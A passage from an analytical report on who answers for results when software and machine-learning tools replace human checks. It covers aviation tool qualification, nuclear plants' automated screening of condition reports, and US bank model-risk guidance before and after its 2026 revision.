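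If the software contains 3,000 decisions and checking each one by hand takes ten minutes, the review takes 500 hours, or about twelve weeks for one person, and the reviewer has to repeat part of it whenever the code changes. Checking a sample would be quicker but would not remove the need to qualify the tool. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes qualification as necessary whenever a company relies on a tool without "full manual verification".

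If the company drops the review, it must qualify the tool. The tool cannot put an error into the flight software, because the probes go only into the test copy. It can only miss a gap in the tests, so it falls under criterion 3, and the company needs to qualify it only to TQL-5 even though the software is Level A. The low level is easier to justify because a missed gap does harm only if the code also has a fault there that the code reviews missed.

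The company first writes a plan for the authority, stating that the tool will replace the manual coverage check and why TQL-5 applies. It then writes down what it needs the tool to do in the tool operational requirements. For the coverage tool, these would specify the programming language, the compiler, the most complicated decision the tool must handle and exactly when it may mark a condition as covered.

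Next, the company installs the tool on the computers where its engineers will use it and tests it there against those requirements. It might write a hundred small programs with known gaps in their tests, including the spoiler decision without test 2, work out the right answers by hand, and see whether the tool finds every gap. The company must also check that the requirements are complete. If they leave out decisions inside loops, the tool could pass every test and still be unsuitable for the project.

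The remaining evidence is mostly record-keeping. The company has to identify and archive the exact version of the tool, and its quality staff have to confirm that everyone followed the plan. The one exception is an analysis of the tool's known problems. For example, if the tool is known to misjudge decisions with more than 20 conditions, the company could forbid programmers to write such decisions, or review those few by hand. Pothon admits that this analysis may be difficult if the tool maker supplies no information.

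Unlike a blood bank with its crossmatch program, a company cannot test a coverage tool on every possible case, so the value of the evidence depends on how well somebody chose the hundred examples. But a conventional coverage tool applies the same rules to each decision, so it is reasonable to expect a tool that handles three conditions correctly in one place to do so elsewhere.

### Who answers for the result

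The applicant, the company seeking approval for the aircraft or equipment, answers for the software and every tool used to make it. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant must carry out the planned work and produce data showing that it met the objectives. It submits some of this data and must make the rest available to the agency on request. The US Federal Aviation Administration's equivalent document, *AC 20-115D* (2017), sets the same requirements and contains the same correlation of criteria and levels.

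If the tool missed a gap in the tests and that gap contributed to an accident, the applicant would have to explain why it dropped the manual review. It would have a better answer than the brake factory, because it would have told the authority in advance which step the tool would replace, what the tool had to do and how the applicant had tested it. Investigators could then question whoever wrote the requirements or chose the examples.

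Software quality assurance staff are the quality function in this industry. DO-178C requires them to be independent of the developers and to have the authority to get problems corrected. Before release, they carry out a conformity review to check that the required records exist and that the team followed the plans the certification authority approved. For the coverage tool, they would check that the engineers used the version the company had qualified, on the same kind of computer, and that somebody had analysed its known problems. They do not repeat the coverage check. Their sign-off covers the process, so they could fairly be blamed if the engineers had used the wrong version, but not for a hidden fault in the right one.

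The authority reviews the plan early, when it can still object to the tool's use or demand a higher level, and it can withhold approval at the end. In Bovens's terms, it is a forum that asks many of its questions before any harm occurs. But it can request most of the records and doesn't have to read them, so a weak set of test examples may go unnoticed. After an accident, it would also be questioning an arrangement it had accepted.

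*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) states that the user has full responsibility for qualifying a tool and the supplier can only support it. Tool makers commonly sell a qualification kit, which may contain a description of the tool, instructions, test reports and a list of error messages. They cannot sell a tool that is already qualified for every customer, because each qualification applies to one system. Pothon describes the usual division of work for commercial tools, in which the maker writes its own version of the operational requirements and tests the tool against them. The user adds whatever its project needs, installs the tool, checks that it suits the project and deals with the authority. Both keep their own records and carry out their own quality assurance.

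At TQL-5 the user can qualify the tool without the maker's help. At the higher levels the user needs records of how the maker designed and tested the tool, and may not be able to get them. DO-330 allows the user of a commercial tool to produce missing data itself. If the tool falls under criterion 2, the user can instead qualify it at TQL-5 and do the work it had hoped to skip.

Some of this would have helped in Panama, because the hospital would have had to write down and test its way of tracing the blocks and ask about known problems. But if a tool maker concealed a fault, as Multidata did according to FDA's inspectors, the user would have only its own tests. EASA addresses its guidance to applicants, holders of design approvals and developers of airborne equipment, not to the makers of the tools they use. The applicant would still have to explain the failure to the authority and pursue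 the tool maker under their contract.

### Whether a learning tool could qualify

DO-178C and DO-330 date from 2011, before engineers could ask a language model to write a program. The two regulators' 2017 guidance refers companies to extra rules for three newer techniques: model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, which use mathematical proof. It lists none for machine learning, so a company that wants to use a generative tool has to start from the general rule.

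The rule allows a language model to draft flight software. If engineers review and test the code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, the company claims no credit for the model and does not have to qualify it. FDA took much the same position on Purolea's documents. Engineers still have to do the checking, though, and the checks must be independent of the model. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misreading of a requirement, and the tests will pass despite the error.

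A company could reduce that cost by checking the model's code with conventional tools that it has qualified. DO-330's supporting material covers using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. According to Pothon, the company has to make sure that no single error can affect both tools, for example by using tools that separate teams built on different technical principles, and consider any components the tools share. It must also establish which objectives the qualified tool covers. A conventional analysis program might find every breach of the coding rules and every possible division by zero, but it probably couldn't tell that the spoilers should also open when only the right wheels carry weight. Somebody who understands the requirement would still have to check that.

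Skipping the review of Level A code would require the language model to be qualified at TQL-1, and it is hard to see how it could be. Confidence in a qualified code generator rests on written rules that define how each part of the input becomes code. The tool maker verifies each rule and then tests whether the program follows it. A language model has no such rules, so its maker has nothing equivalent to verify. The tool could not meet DO-330's objectives, so the standard does not have to ban it.

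Tools that only look for errors are a harder case. TQL-5 takes what the user group calls a "full black box approach", so the evidence includes nothing about how the maker built the tool. In principle, a company could write operational requirements for a trained model that reviews code, test it on examples and claim credit for its reviews. It could do this even for Level A software, because criterion 3 leads to TQL-5 at every software level.

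Some of the practical difficulties can be solved. A requirement that the model "find mistakes" is too vague to test, so the company can instead require it to flag every division whose divisor could be zero. The company can also freeze the model and make its answers repeatable, as Europe's draft rules for drug factories would require.

The main difficulty is deciding what the tests prove. If a conventional program finds the gap in a hundred varied examples, engineers can read its rules, or at least assume that it has some, and expect the same result on similar code. A trained model might find all hundred and miss the next one because a programmer had named the variables differently. The company could measure the model's miss rate on a much larger sample and compare it with that of human reviewers. That would suit the original aim of the committee behind DO-330, which, according to Pothon,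 was assurance that tools were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. But the objectives at TQL-5 require evidence that the tool meets its requirements. An authority would have to decide whether a requirement such as "finds 99 per cent of these faults" is acceptable, and who would look for the remaining one per cent.

Most current work in aviation concerns a different use, machine learning inside the aircraft or in ground equipment. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint group on this in 2019. The group began with a gap analysis, which SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* says was meant to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The basic problem is that those standards expect engineers to trace every line of code back to a requirement, and a trained model has no lines of code that correspond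 to particular requirements. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page for its half of the group, instead emphasises the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. That explanation is less convincing, because a model that has stopped learning can give the same output for the same input every time.

The group's main product will be a standard that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In slides for an FAA technical meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter of 2026 after the draft drew extensive comments, but also described strong agreement on the technical content. The group's page lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of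 31 December 2026.

Regulators are building on the draft before it is final. EASA cited it in its first proposed rules on AI assurance, which were open for comment until early 2026. EASA then took comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper on AI, which sets out its thinking for companies planning to use machine learning. The second issue covered applications that support people or work alongside them.

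Even a finished ED-324 would not settle the matter for tools. Its title refers to aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning", and a model that engineers use to review code is not installed on the aircraft. Companies might borrow its methods for judging training data or testing a model, but an authority would still have to accept those methods as evidence under DO-330.

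*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that machine learning in flight software can meet the objectives for Level D, despite major incompatibilities with traditional development, because only a limited subset of the objectives applies there. Acceptance might therefore come first at that level. A learned tool has a similar advantage at TQL-5, where the company has to show least about how the tool works. But failure of Level D software has only minor consequences, while a TQL-5 tool may be checking the software that keeps the aircraft in the air. An authority could reasonably refuse credit for a trained model at Level A and grant it at Level D, although the table of levels would treat both cases the same.

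## Nuclear plants: software that sorts safety reports

US nuclear regulation has a broader rule about delegated work than aviation, where the authority agrees in advance which checks a tool may replace. Under Criterion I of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 (eCFR), a licensee, the company that holds the licence for a nuclear plant, may delegate any part of its quality assurance work to others but "shall retain responsibility" for the programme.

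The appendix dates from 1970 and lists contractors, agents and consultants as examples of who might be given the work. A company that buys a program from a vendor has hired a contractor, so the clause applies. A company that writes its own program has not delegated the work outside the company, so it remains responsible. The eCFR's *Quality assurance organization* repeats the clause for the storage of spent fuel. *Quality assurance organization* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also licenses US nuclear plants, repeats it for the transport of radioactive material.

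A company needs staff to keep this responsibility in practice. The NRC's *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements* requires an applicant to have "retained and exercised" responsibility for quality assurance. If the applicant delegates major parts of the work, it must describe how far its managers oversee that work, the qualifications of the people overseeing it and how it decides how many of them it needs. The managers in Panama would have struggled to explain how they decided on staff numbers. Appendix B also requires quality staff to have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems and verify that they have been solved.

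### From a fault report to a repair

Criterion XVI of the same appendix requires a licensee to promptly find and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures, malfunctions and defective equipment. If a condition is significant, the licensee must also find its cause, act to stop it from happening again, and report it to the appropriate managers.

Plants meet this requirement through a corrective action programme. Anyone who notices a problem, such as oil under a pump or a skipped step in a procedure, writes a condition report. EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) describes the usual next steps. The writer's manager checks the report, and a screening group decides whether the condition is adverse to quality, how severe it is, which department should deal with it and what work to order. A group of more senior managers then reviews the result.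 A report ranked as serious leads to an investigation of the cause, while a minor one may lead only to a repair or a record for later analysis. Ranking a report is therefore a safety decision, even though nobody releases a product.

Screening safety reports is expensive and mostly dull. EPRI, a non-profit institute that does research for electricity companies, surveyed several unnamed US utilities. A plant at Utility D produced about 9,000 reports a year and spent 1.01 million dollars on screening them, or roughly 112 dollars each. Five or six people met four times a week, with help from 20 to 30 others. At Utility A, the three highest severity levels made up less than 1 per cent of about 410,000 reports. Screeners therefore spend most of their time confirming that minor problems are minor. A program that took over the easy cases could give them more time for the others, and EPRI says some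 plants may choose to use the saved hours this way.

EPRI commissioned its guidance from Nuclearn, a company that sells AI software to nuclear plants. Nuclearn could therefore benefit from the guidance's advice to consider working with an experienced vendor, although the survey also includes a pilot that failed.

### Learning from earlier screeners

Most of a condition report is free text, so the program has to classify language. Keyword rules, which some plants considered first, easily misclassify reports. A rule that treats any mention of the high-pressure safety injection system as a nuclear safety issue would also flag a report that an operator arrived late for a training session about the system.

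Utilities therefore train classifiers on their old reports. The developers collect tens of thousands of reports and the decisions people made on them, then adjust the classifier until its answers match those decisions as closely as possible. A simple classifier counts how often each word appears in a report, and a more advanced one also uses the words' context. The developers must leave out anything that staff added to a report after screening. If the training data included the later cause investigation, for example, the classifier could learn that reports with an investigation are serious. It would then do very well in tests but fail on new reports at the plant, which have no investigation yet.

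A more basic limit is that the program learns from the screeners' decisions, which may be wrong. EPRI estimates from experience that people get most screening decisions right 95 to 99 per cent of the time. It puts the human error rate as high as 25 per cent or more for trend codes, the labels that let a plant count similar events. Testing a program against old decisions measures how often it agrees with the screeners, so if they regularly underrated one kind of fault, a program that did the same would score well.

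EPRI argues that plants should compare a program with fallible human screeners rather than demand perfection. That is a fair standard for judging the number of mistakes, but it is less useful for judging their pattern. Several screeners with different backgrounds may not all overlook the same fault, whereas a program that underrates a fault will probably do so every time.

### When the program hands a report to people

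The program gives each answer a confidence score, meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. If the score is above a threshold the plant chooses, the program's answer stands. If it is below, the report goes to the screening group.

EPRI gives an example of how to choose the threshold. Suppose a correct automatic decision saves 100 dollars and a wrong one costs 2,400 dollars. At confidence *p*, the expected saving is 100 × *p* and the expected cost is 2,400 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 2,400 / (2,400 + 100), or 96 per cent. If the plant lowered the threshold to 95 per cent and the program automatically decided 100 more reports at that confidence, the 95 correct decisions would save 9,500 dollars and the five wrong ones would cost 12,000 dollars.

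The result depends on the figure of 2,400 dollars. EPRI admits that the cost of a wrong decision is hard to calculate, and says companies usually count only direct costs such as reclassifying the report. If one wrong decision in 10,000 also led to damage worth 100 million dollars, the average cost of an error would rise by 10,000 dollars and the break-even threshold would rise to 99.2 per cent. Nobody has good data on how often a misjudged report contributes to an accident, so the formula's precise result depends on a guess about its most important input.

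EPRI advises plants to start well above the break-even point, because the confidence figures are almost always somewhat wrong. Training can push them towards 0 or 100 per cent, so the program makes more mistakes with high confidence. EPRI also recommends rules that send certain reports, such as those about safety culture or written by auditors, to people whatever the program's confidence. A second program can pick out reports unlike any in the training data, and staff should have an emergency stop that returns all screening to people.

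### What the plants measured

Utility D used a commercial product, IBM's Watson, and first trained it on only 750 reports annotated by hand by staff. The results improved with more training and feedback. Utility E built its own pilot and decided not to automate at the accuracy it reached. Utility G developed its program over several years and made the most progress.

| Plant | What the program ranked | Accuracy | What people still did |
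|---|---|---|---|
| Utility D | whether a condition was adverse to quality, and its severity | 96.9% and 83.1%; both right in 80.0% of reports | the screening group reviewed by exception |
| Utility E | priority | about 79% | all the screening |
| Utility G | severity, department and corrective actions | 100% on severity, among the 20% of reports it handled alone | senior managers reviewed the reports afterwards |

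An accuracy of 96.9 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how common serious reports are. At Utility A, a program that labelled every report minor would be right more than 99 per cent of the time and would miss every serious one. EPRI warns against overlooking this and mentions pilots that attracted interest with 90 per cent accuracy on data where always giving the same answer would have been 88 per cent accurate. The share of serious reports that the program ranked as minor is a more useful measure, but EPRI does not give it for Utility D. If the 96.9 per cent held for a whole year, the program would rank about 280 of the plant's 9,000 reports wrongly, some too high and some too low.

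Utility G was more cautious. Its program made recommendations to the screening group for nearly two years before the company let any report skip the group. The developers took special care with severity because, according to EPRI, calling an adverse condition harmless would have been extremely damaging to the project. In summer 2021 about 10 per cent of reports began to bypass the group. The share later rose to about 20 per cent, or about 4,000 of some 20,000 reports a year.

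The 100 per cent accuracy on those reports is encouraging, but it is unclear how anyone established it. EPRI found no specific quality control method in any of the projects it surveyed, and no company that monitored its program as it would other essential software. Most relied on the people who still reviewed the output. The figure may therefore mean that the managers who saw the reports afterwards did not change the severity, which is weaker evidence than an assessment by someone who had not seen the program's answer.

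EPRI recommends a better test, in which the plant takes a random sample of the reports that the program would have handled alone and sends them through normal screening without telling the screeners. In the long run, the sample is 5 to 10 per cent of those reports. The screened reports also supply new examples for training. The program must not learn from its own earlier decisions, or it will become more confident in its mistakes.

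Such a sample measures common errors well but can easily miss rare ones. At Utility G's scale, a 5 per cent sample would contain 200 reports a year. If the screeners found no errors in it, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, or 60 reports a year. If eight of the 4,000 reports described dangerous conditions and the program had ranked them all as minor, the sample would miss all eight about two times in three.

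### Which reports nobody reads

EPRI's survey does not show any plant closing a condition report that nobody had read. Somebody wrote each one, and at Utility G a report that skipped the screening group still went to the managers' review, with its fields already filled in. The plant removed one of several readings, but it was the one by the group whose job was to question the report. A manager who receives a list of reports already ranked as minor has less reason to open each one.

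Software did replace people in answering some questions about a report. Utility G has assigned all its trend codes automatically since mid-2019. US rules require plants to track whether equipment failures show that maintenance is not working, and engineers at Utility G used to check every report of an equipment failure for this. The company automated part of that review in late 2020, and EPRI thought the program could make about 40 per cent of these decisions with almost no errors. A manager may still read the report for other reasons, but she is unlikely to ask this question if the form already contains an answer. The survey dates from 2022, and plants may have automated more since.

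### Why a wrong ranking stays hidden

If somebody wrongly ranks a condition report as minor, nothing new happens to expose the mistake. A leaking valve keeps leaking, and because nobody investigates the cause, nobody collects the evidence that would have shown the ranking to be wrong. If a quality unit wrongly approves a drug batch, however, the batch goes to patients, some of whom may fall ill. Their doctors may complain, and the company can trace the batch and find out who signed.

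Investigators correct rankings that are too high. If the program ranks a loose cupboard door as a serious fault, an investigator will spend an hour on it and lower the ranking. A plant that looks only at corrections will therefore see most of the rankings that were too high and few that were too low. EPRI suggests saving a copy of each report when the program handles it and counting any difference from the final version as a possible error, but this method counts a wrong ranking as correct if nobody revisits it.

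People made the same kind of mistake long before they had classifiers. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's pressure. For several years staff had reported boric acid deposits on the lid and rust that clogged air filters inside the containment building. The plant mostly treated these as separate nuisances, cleaning up and changing the filters. The lining held, and nobody was hurt.

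A classifier trained on that plant's records would have learned to rate rust in the filters as minor, and might have done so with high confidence, because staff had treated so many earlier reports the same way. A person could have asked where the rust was coming from, although for years nobody there traced it to its source. Trend codes are partly meant to show when many small events share a cause. EPRI recommends automating them first because a single wrong code does little harm. That is true of one code, but a plant that lets a program rank its reports relies more on the trend codes to expose what the program has underrated. If the ranking and coding programs learned from the same records, both may miss the same problems.

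### Who decides how much to leave to the program

Once the software handles part of the screening, the people who set its threshold decide how many mistakes the plant accepts. They have more influence over which reports a person reads than any member of the screening group does. EPRI says the department that runs the corrective action programme, not the IT department, should own the results.

EPRI's example chart of duties, which lists responsibility for a task separately from accountability for it, is less clear. For retraining the program, it lists the developers as responsible and the corrective action team as accountable. For changing the threshold, it lists the corrective action team as responsible and nobody as accountable. This may be an oversight, and EPRI offers the chart only as a starting point. But if a plant copied it, nobody would be named to answer for the most important choice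 about the program. Under Criterion I, the licensee would still be answerable as a company.

EPRI asks plants to record, for each automated decision, the threshold, the exact version of the program, the categories it could assign and the data it used. An inspector could then reconstruct why a report from three years ago skipped the screening group. She could also question the person who changed the threshold, if the plant recorded who did so and why.

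Other people at the plant can affect the program without knowing it. EPRI gives the example of a maintenance team that changes its name. A human screener would adapt in a day, but the program may treat the renamed team's reports as coming from an unknown team and rank them wrongly. Utility G responded by adding notes to its procedures, so anyone revising one can see which program depends on it and must inform the program's owner.

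### The regulator's own reviewers

NRC inspectors examine corrective action programmes, so an outsider may still find a report that the plant underrated. But regulators could also come to rely on AI. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) considers reviewers who use AI to summarise a company's safety documents, check them against requirements or flag anomalies. Adam Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, a Washington research organisation that favours nuclear power.

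Stein is mainly concerned with automation bias, and his central question is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" A reviewer whose tool has flagged nothing may take that as evidence that nothing is wrong, much as a plant manager might when a report is ranked low.

Nuclear review is slow, which helps in some ways. A licensing decision can take years and pass through several layers of staff, and reviewers have to justify their conclusions in writing. But Stein argues that slow work has its own risks. Over months, a reviewer whose tool is usually right learns that checking it is usually a waste of time. Staff who stop doing routine checks forget how, and each team member may assume a colleague has looked at the tool's output. He cites experiments in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing what automation had missed. If reviewers copy the tool's reasoning into the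 record, the written justification is no longer a safeguard.

Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation, because regulators have barely begun to use such tools. He reasons from medicine, aviation and the Patriot missile batteries, where people made decisions in minutes or seconds. His account of how reviewers might change over several years is plausible, but nobody has yet observed such a change in a nuclear regulator.

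He proposes five controls:

- For safety-significant conclusions, a qualified reviewer forms her own view before she sees the tool's.
- The tool shows its uncertainty, assumptions and limits prominently.
- Every finding links to the requirement and the documents it depends on.
- Staff regularly do some reviews without AI, to keep their skills.
- Named people answer for each judgement, and managers track how reviewers behave.

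The first control works well against wrong conclusions but much less well against omissions, because a second reviewer has no conclusion to check when the tool never mentions a problem. The reviews without AI are more useful for finding omissions, since staff can compare their findings with the tool's. Stein also suggests inserting deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewers detect. If reviewers change fewer and fewer of the tool's findings, either the tool has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking, and managers can use that count to tell which.

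Stein notes that the NRC already has detailed guidance on how people work with automation, but the agency uses it to judge the companies it regulates. He wants the NRC to apply the same discipline to its own reviews, starting by deciding explicitly what the tool should do and what people must continue to do.

All of this needs experienced reviewers. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Crowell was not talking about AI, but a shortage of reviewers makes AI tools more attractive and leaves fewer people to notice the tools' mistakes.

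### Three regulators and one licence holder

The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper on AI in 2024. It offers principles for developers and users but sets no binding requirements. It sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. Applied to condition reports, this means a program's category can change even if its code doesn't. At Utility G, the program had little autonomy in 2020, when it advised the screening group, and it gained more when the company let reports bypass the group.

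The United States, Britain and Canada all belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires each government to ensure that the "prime responsibility" for a plant's safety rests with the licence holder. In the United States, Criterion I applies that principle to delegated quality work. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a licensee to keep enough in-house expertise to understand and judge what its suppliers provide. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission likewise holds its licensees answerable for work they give to contractors. A vendor of screening software therefore cannot take over the licensee's responsibility in any of the three countries, regardless of its contract with the plant.

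These rules assign the duty to a company, but they don't guarantee that a particular person at the plant could have caught a wrongly ranked report. After an accident, a plant could comply with Criterion I by accepting responsibility, explaining how its program worked and showing its records, even if nobody had been in a position to notice the error.

In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a wide revision of US reactor rules that would let licensees choose a different quality assurance framework that the agency calls internationally aligned. Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026) identifies this framework as a new Appendix T, a performance-based alternative to Appendix B. Licensees could also change some analysis methods that now need the NRC's review, if they have an acceptable programme for verifying and validating them, according to the American Nuclear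 Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. The NRC's website says the presidential order behind the revision was signed on 23 May 2025 and calls for final rules within 18 months, or by late November 2026.

A licensee that chose Appendix T would no longer work under Criterion I. If the final version of Appendix T had no equivalent clause, the company would still have to answer to the NRC under its licence. But plant staff and vendors would lose a short sentence that settles in advance who is responsible, and after an accident lawyers might have to argue the question from more general rules.

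## Banks: independent challenge of models

Bank supervisors have written down in unusual detail who builds a model, who uses it, who checks it and who answers for it. The US nuclear rules leave this largely to each plant. A bank's decisions about models are not safety decisions, because a bank that relies on a faulty model usually loses money or turns away a customer it should have accepted, and nobody is injured.

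In banking, a model is a method that uses statistics or economic theory to turn data into numerical estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will not repay. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, on how banks should control such models. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with shorter, less demanding guidance.

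### Owners, validators and the board

Suppose a bank's mortgage department uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default. Under the 2011 guidance, someone in the department owns the model and has "ultimate accountability" for its use and performance, within the bank's policies. The owner must ensure that the developers built the model properly and that it has passed validation, a review of whether it works as intended.

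The validators should be people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the result. Developers may do some of the testing themselves if an independent person reviews it critically and does further work. Risk-control staff organise the validation and have the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal auditors check whether the validators are competent and whether anyone acts on their reports, but do not repeat the tests. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models, listing who is responsible for developing and validating each one.

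The board of directors is "ultimately responsible", but it normally leaves the work to senior managers, who must assign competent staff, make sure that validators really question the models, and fix the problems the validators find. So if the mortgage model fails, the owner has to explain why she used it, the validators have to explain why they passed it, and the managers have to explain why they gave the validators the time they did. In Panama, no court ever asked the hospital's managers to explain how much time they had allowed for checking.

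The agencies' central idea was "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. They thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are better when the challengers work apart from the developers and the bank pays them for the quality of their reviews. Competence means enough technical skill to find a mistake, and influence means enough rank and support from above that somebody has to act on what they find.

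The agencies also explained that a model's users know the business best but make poor challengers, because they tend to question results that hurt them and accept results that help them. A mortgage manager whose bonus depends on lending will complain about a model that rejects too many applicants, but probably not about one that accepts too many. The engineer at the brake factory works outside production for the same reason.

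### Checking a model against what happened

Validators review a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its estimates with actual results. The comparison, called back-testing, gives banks an advantage over nuclear plants, where a wrongly ranked report can go unnoticed for years.

A common example is value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If that share is 1 per cent, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on nine days, either the model is too optimistic or the bank has been very unlucky, since a correct model would produce nine or more such days only about once in a thousand years. That calculation assumes that days are independent, but bad days often come together, so the 2011 guidance also told banks to look for clusters.

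When a bank back-tests a lending model, it can check whether accepted borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant can therefore look excellent, because the bank has no repayment data on the people it rejected.

The agencies also asked banks to study overrides, cases in which staff set the model's answer aside. If overrides are frequent, or usually turn out better than the model's answer, the model probably needs rebuilding.

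Many banks buy models from vendors who keep the code secret. Under the 2011 guidance, banks still had to require evidence from the vendor about how it had designed and tested the model and where the model might fail. If a bank couldn't see inside the model, it could change the inputs to check whether the outputs changed sensibly, compare the results with those of another model, and track the model's performance on its own customers. It also needed a plan for losing the vendor. A hospital that had checked its planning program this way would have had a good chance of noticing that tracing the same blocks differently doubled the treatment time.

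### The power to reject

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found serious faults in a model was not to use it, or was to use it only under "very tight constraints" until they were fixed. The agencies wrote that "the model should be rejected" if the faults were too severe to fix, but they did not say by whom. Validators had the authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and control staff could restrict use, but each bank chose who made the final decision.

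If a bank's model validator can only comment, the mortgage department can accept her easy suggestions, promise to consider the hard ones and start using the model anyway. If she can reject the model, the department has to answer her objections first, and the developers have a reason to fix problems before she sees them. Federal rules give the quality unit in a US drug factory the same power to reject batches.

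In January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared, a unit of JPMorgan Chase was exceeding its risk limits and wanted a new value-at-risk model approved quickly. The bank's model reviewers noticed that the model relied on staff copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. They approved it on the understanding that the unit would automate the process, but the unit never finished doing so. The new model roughly halved the unit's reported risk, partly because a spreadsheet formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank eventually lost about 6 billion dollars on the portfolio. The model made the growing positions look much safer than they were, though it did not cause the losses by itself.

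JPMorgan's reviewers could have refused the model. In January 2013 the bank's own task force reported evidence that they had sped up their review under pressure from the trading unit, and said this might have made them more willing to overlook the model's flaws. The bank had in effect approved the model with conditions, the middle option in the guidance, and nobody withdrew it when the unit failed to meet those conditions. Independent challenge works only if reviewers can reject a model, and this case shows that the formal power to do so is not enough if using it means delaying a trading desk that wants quick approval.

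The 2011 guidance suggested that examiners could judge whether validators' power was real by looking for cases in which their findings had led the bank to change a model or its use. A bank whose validators have changed nothing in five years may have excellent modellers, but an examiner would have good reason to ask whether the validators have any real power.

### What the 2026 guidance changed

The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2026 as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

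| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a model | A model owner | Whoever the bank makes responsible for each activity; no model owner |
| Who validates it | People with no stake in the verdict and authority to take findings higher | People with technical knowledge; a rigorous review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing to bring about change |
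| A model with severe faults | The bank should reject it | The bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
| Board and senior management | The board is ultimately responsible; managers have listed duties | No specific duties |
| Vendor models | The vendor supplies evidence and test results; the bank validates its own use and plans for losing the vendor | The bank tries to understand the model, then validates and monitors it |

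*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, concludes that the agencies put less emphasis on independence. That is true of reporting lines and pay, but the agencies also made independence an explicit part of the definition of effective challenge, having previously covered it under incentives. The bigger loss is in challengers' power. A challenger still needs enough standing "to effect any change", which could include stopping a model, but the agencies no longer tell banks to reject a hopeless model or to give control staff the authority to restrict it.

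The agencies also wrote that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. Examiners record supervisory criticism when they want a bank to correct something, which is usually how guidance has any effect. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of the law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor control of models. An examiner can therefore still object when an unchecked model nearly makes a bank fail, but she has to argue that the practice was dangerous and can't simply cite the guidance.

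The agencies attributed the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC also wanted to reduce unnecessary burden. Orrick adds that, according to industry feedback and recent OCC comments, people had been applying the old guidance more rigidly than its writers intended, especially at small banks. The OCC had already begun to loosen it in October 2025, when it said it would stop giving banks negative feedback solely for how often or how widely they validated models (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks*, 2025). The complaint about rigidity is plausible, since a bank with a handful of simple models gains little from a large validation department. But it is a better argument for exempting small banks than for dropping the sentence about rejecting models at large ones.

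### Generative AI, left out and partly brought back

The new guidance covers ordinary statistical models and most machine learning. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must choose suitable controls for these as part of their general risk management.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects that the agencies removed them without a replacement. It points out that when several agents work in a chain, each using the previous one's output, one error can spread through the whole process. It also asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each of its AI agents without first making a phone call. Under the 2011 guidance, that person would have been the model owner, a role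 the new text no longer mentions even for ordinary models. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to deal with the risks.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies will issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request collects comments and imposes no rules. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described it as still planned in June, and the agencies do not seem to have issued it by late November. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' computer systems. That request touches on AI agents but not on who should validate a model.

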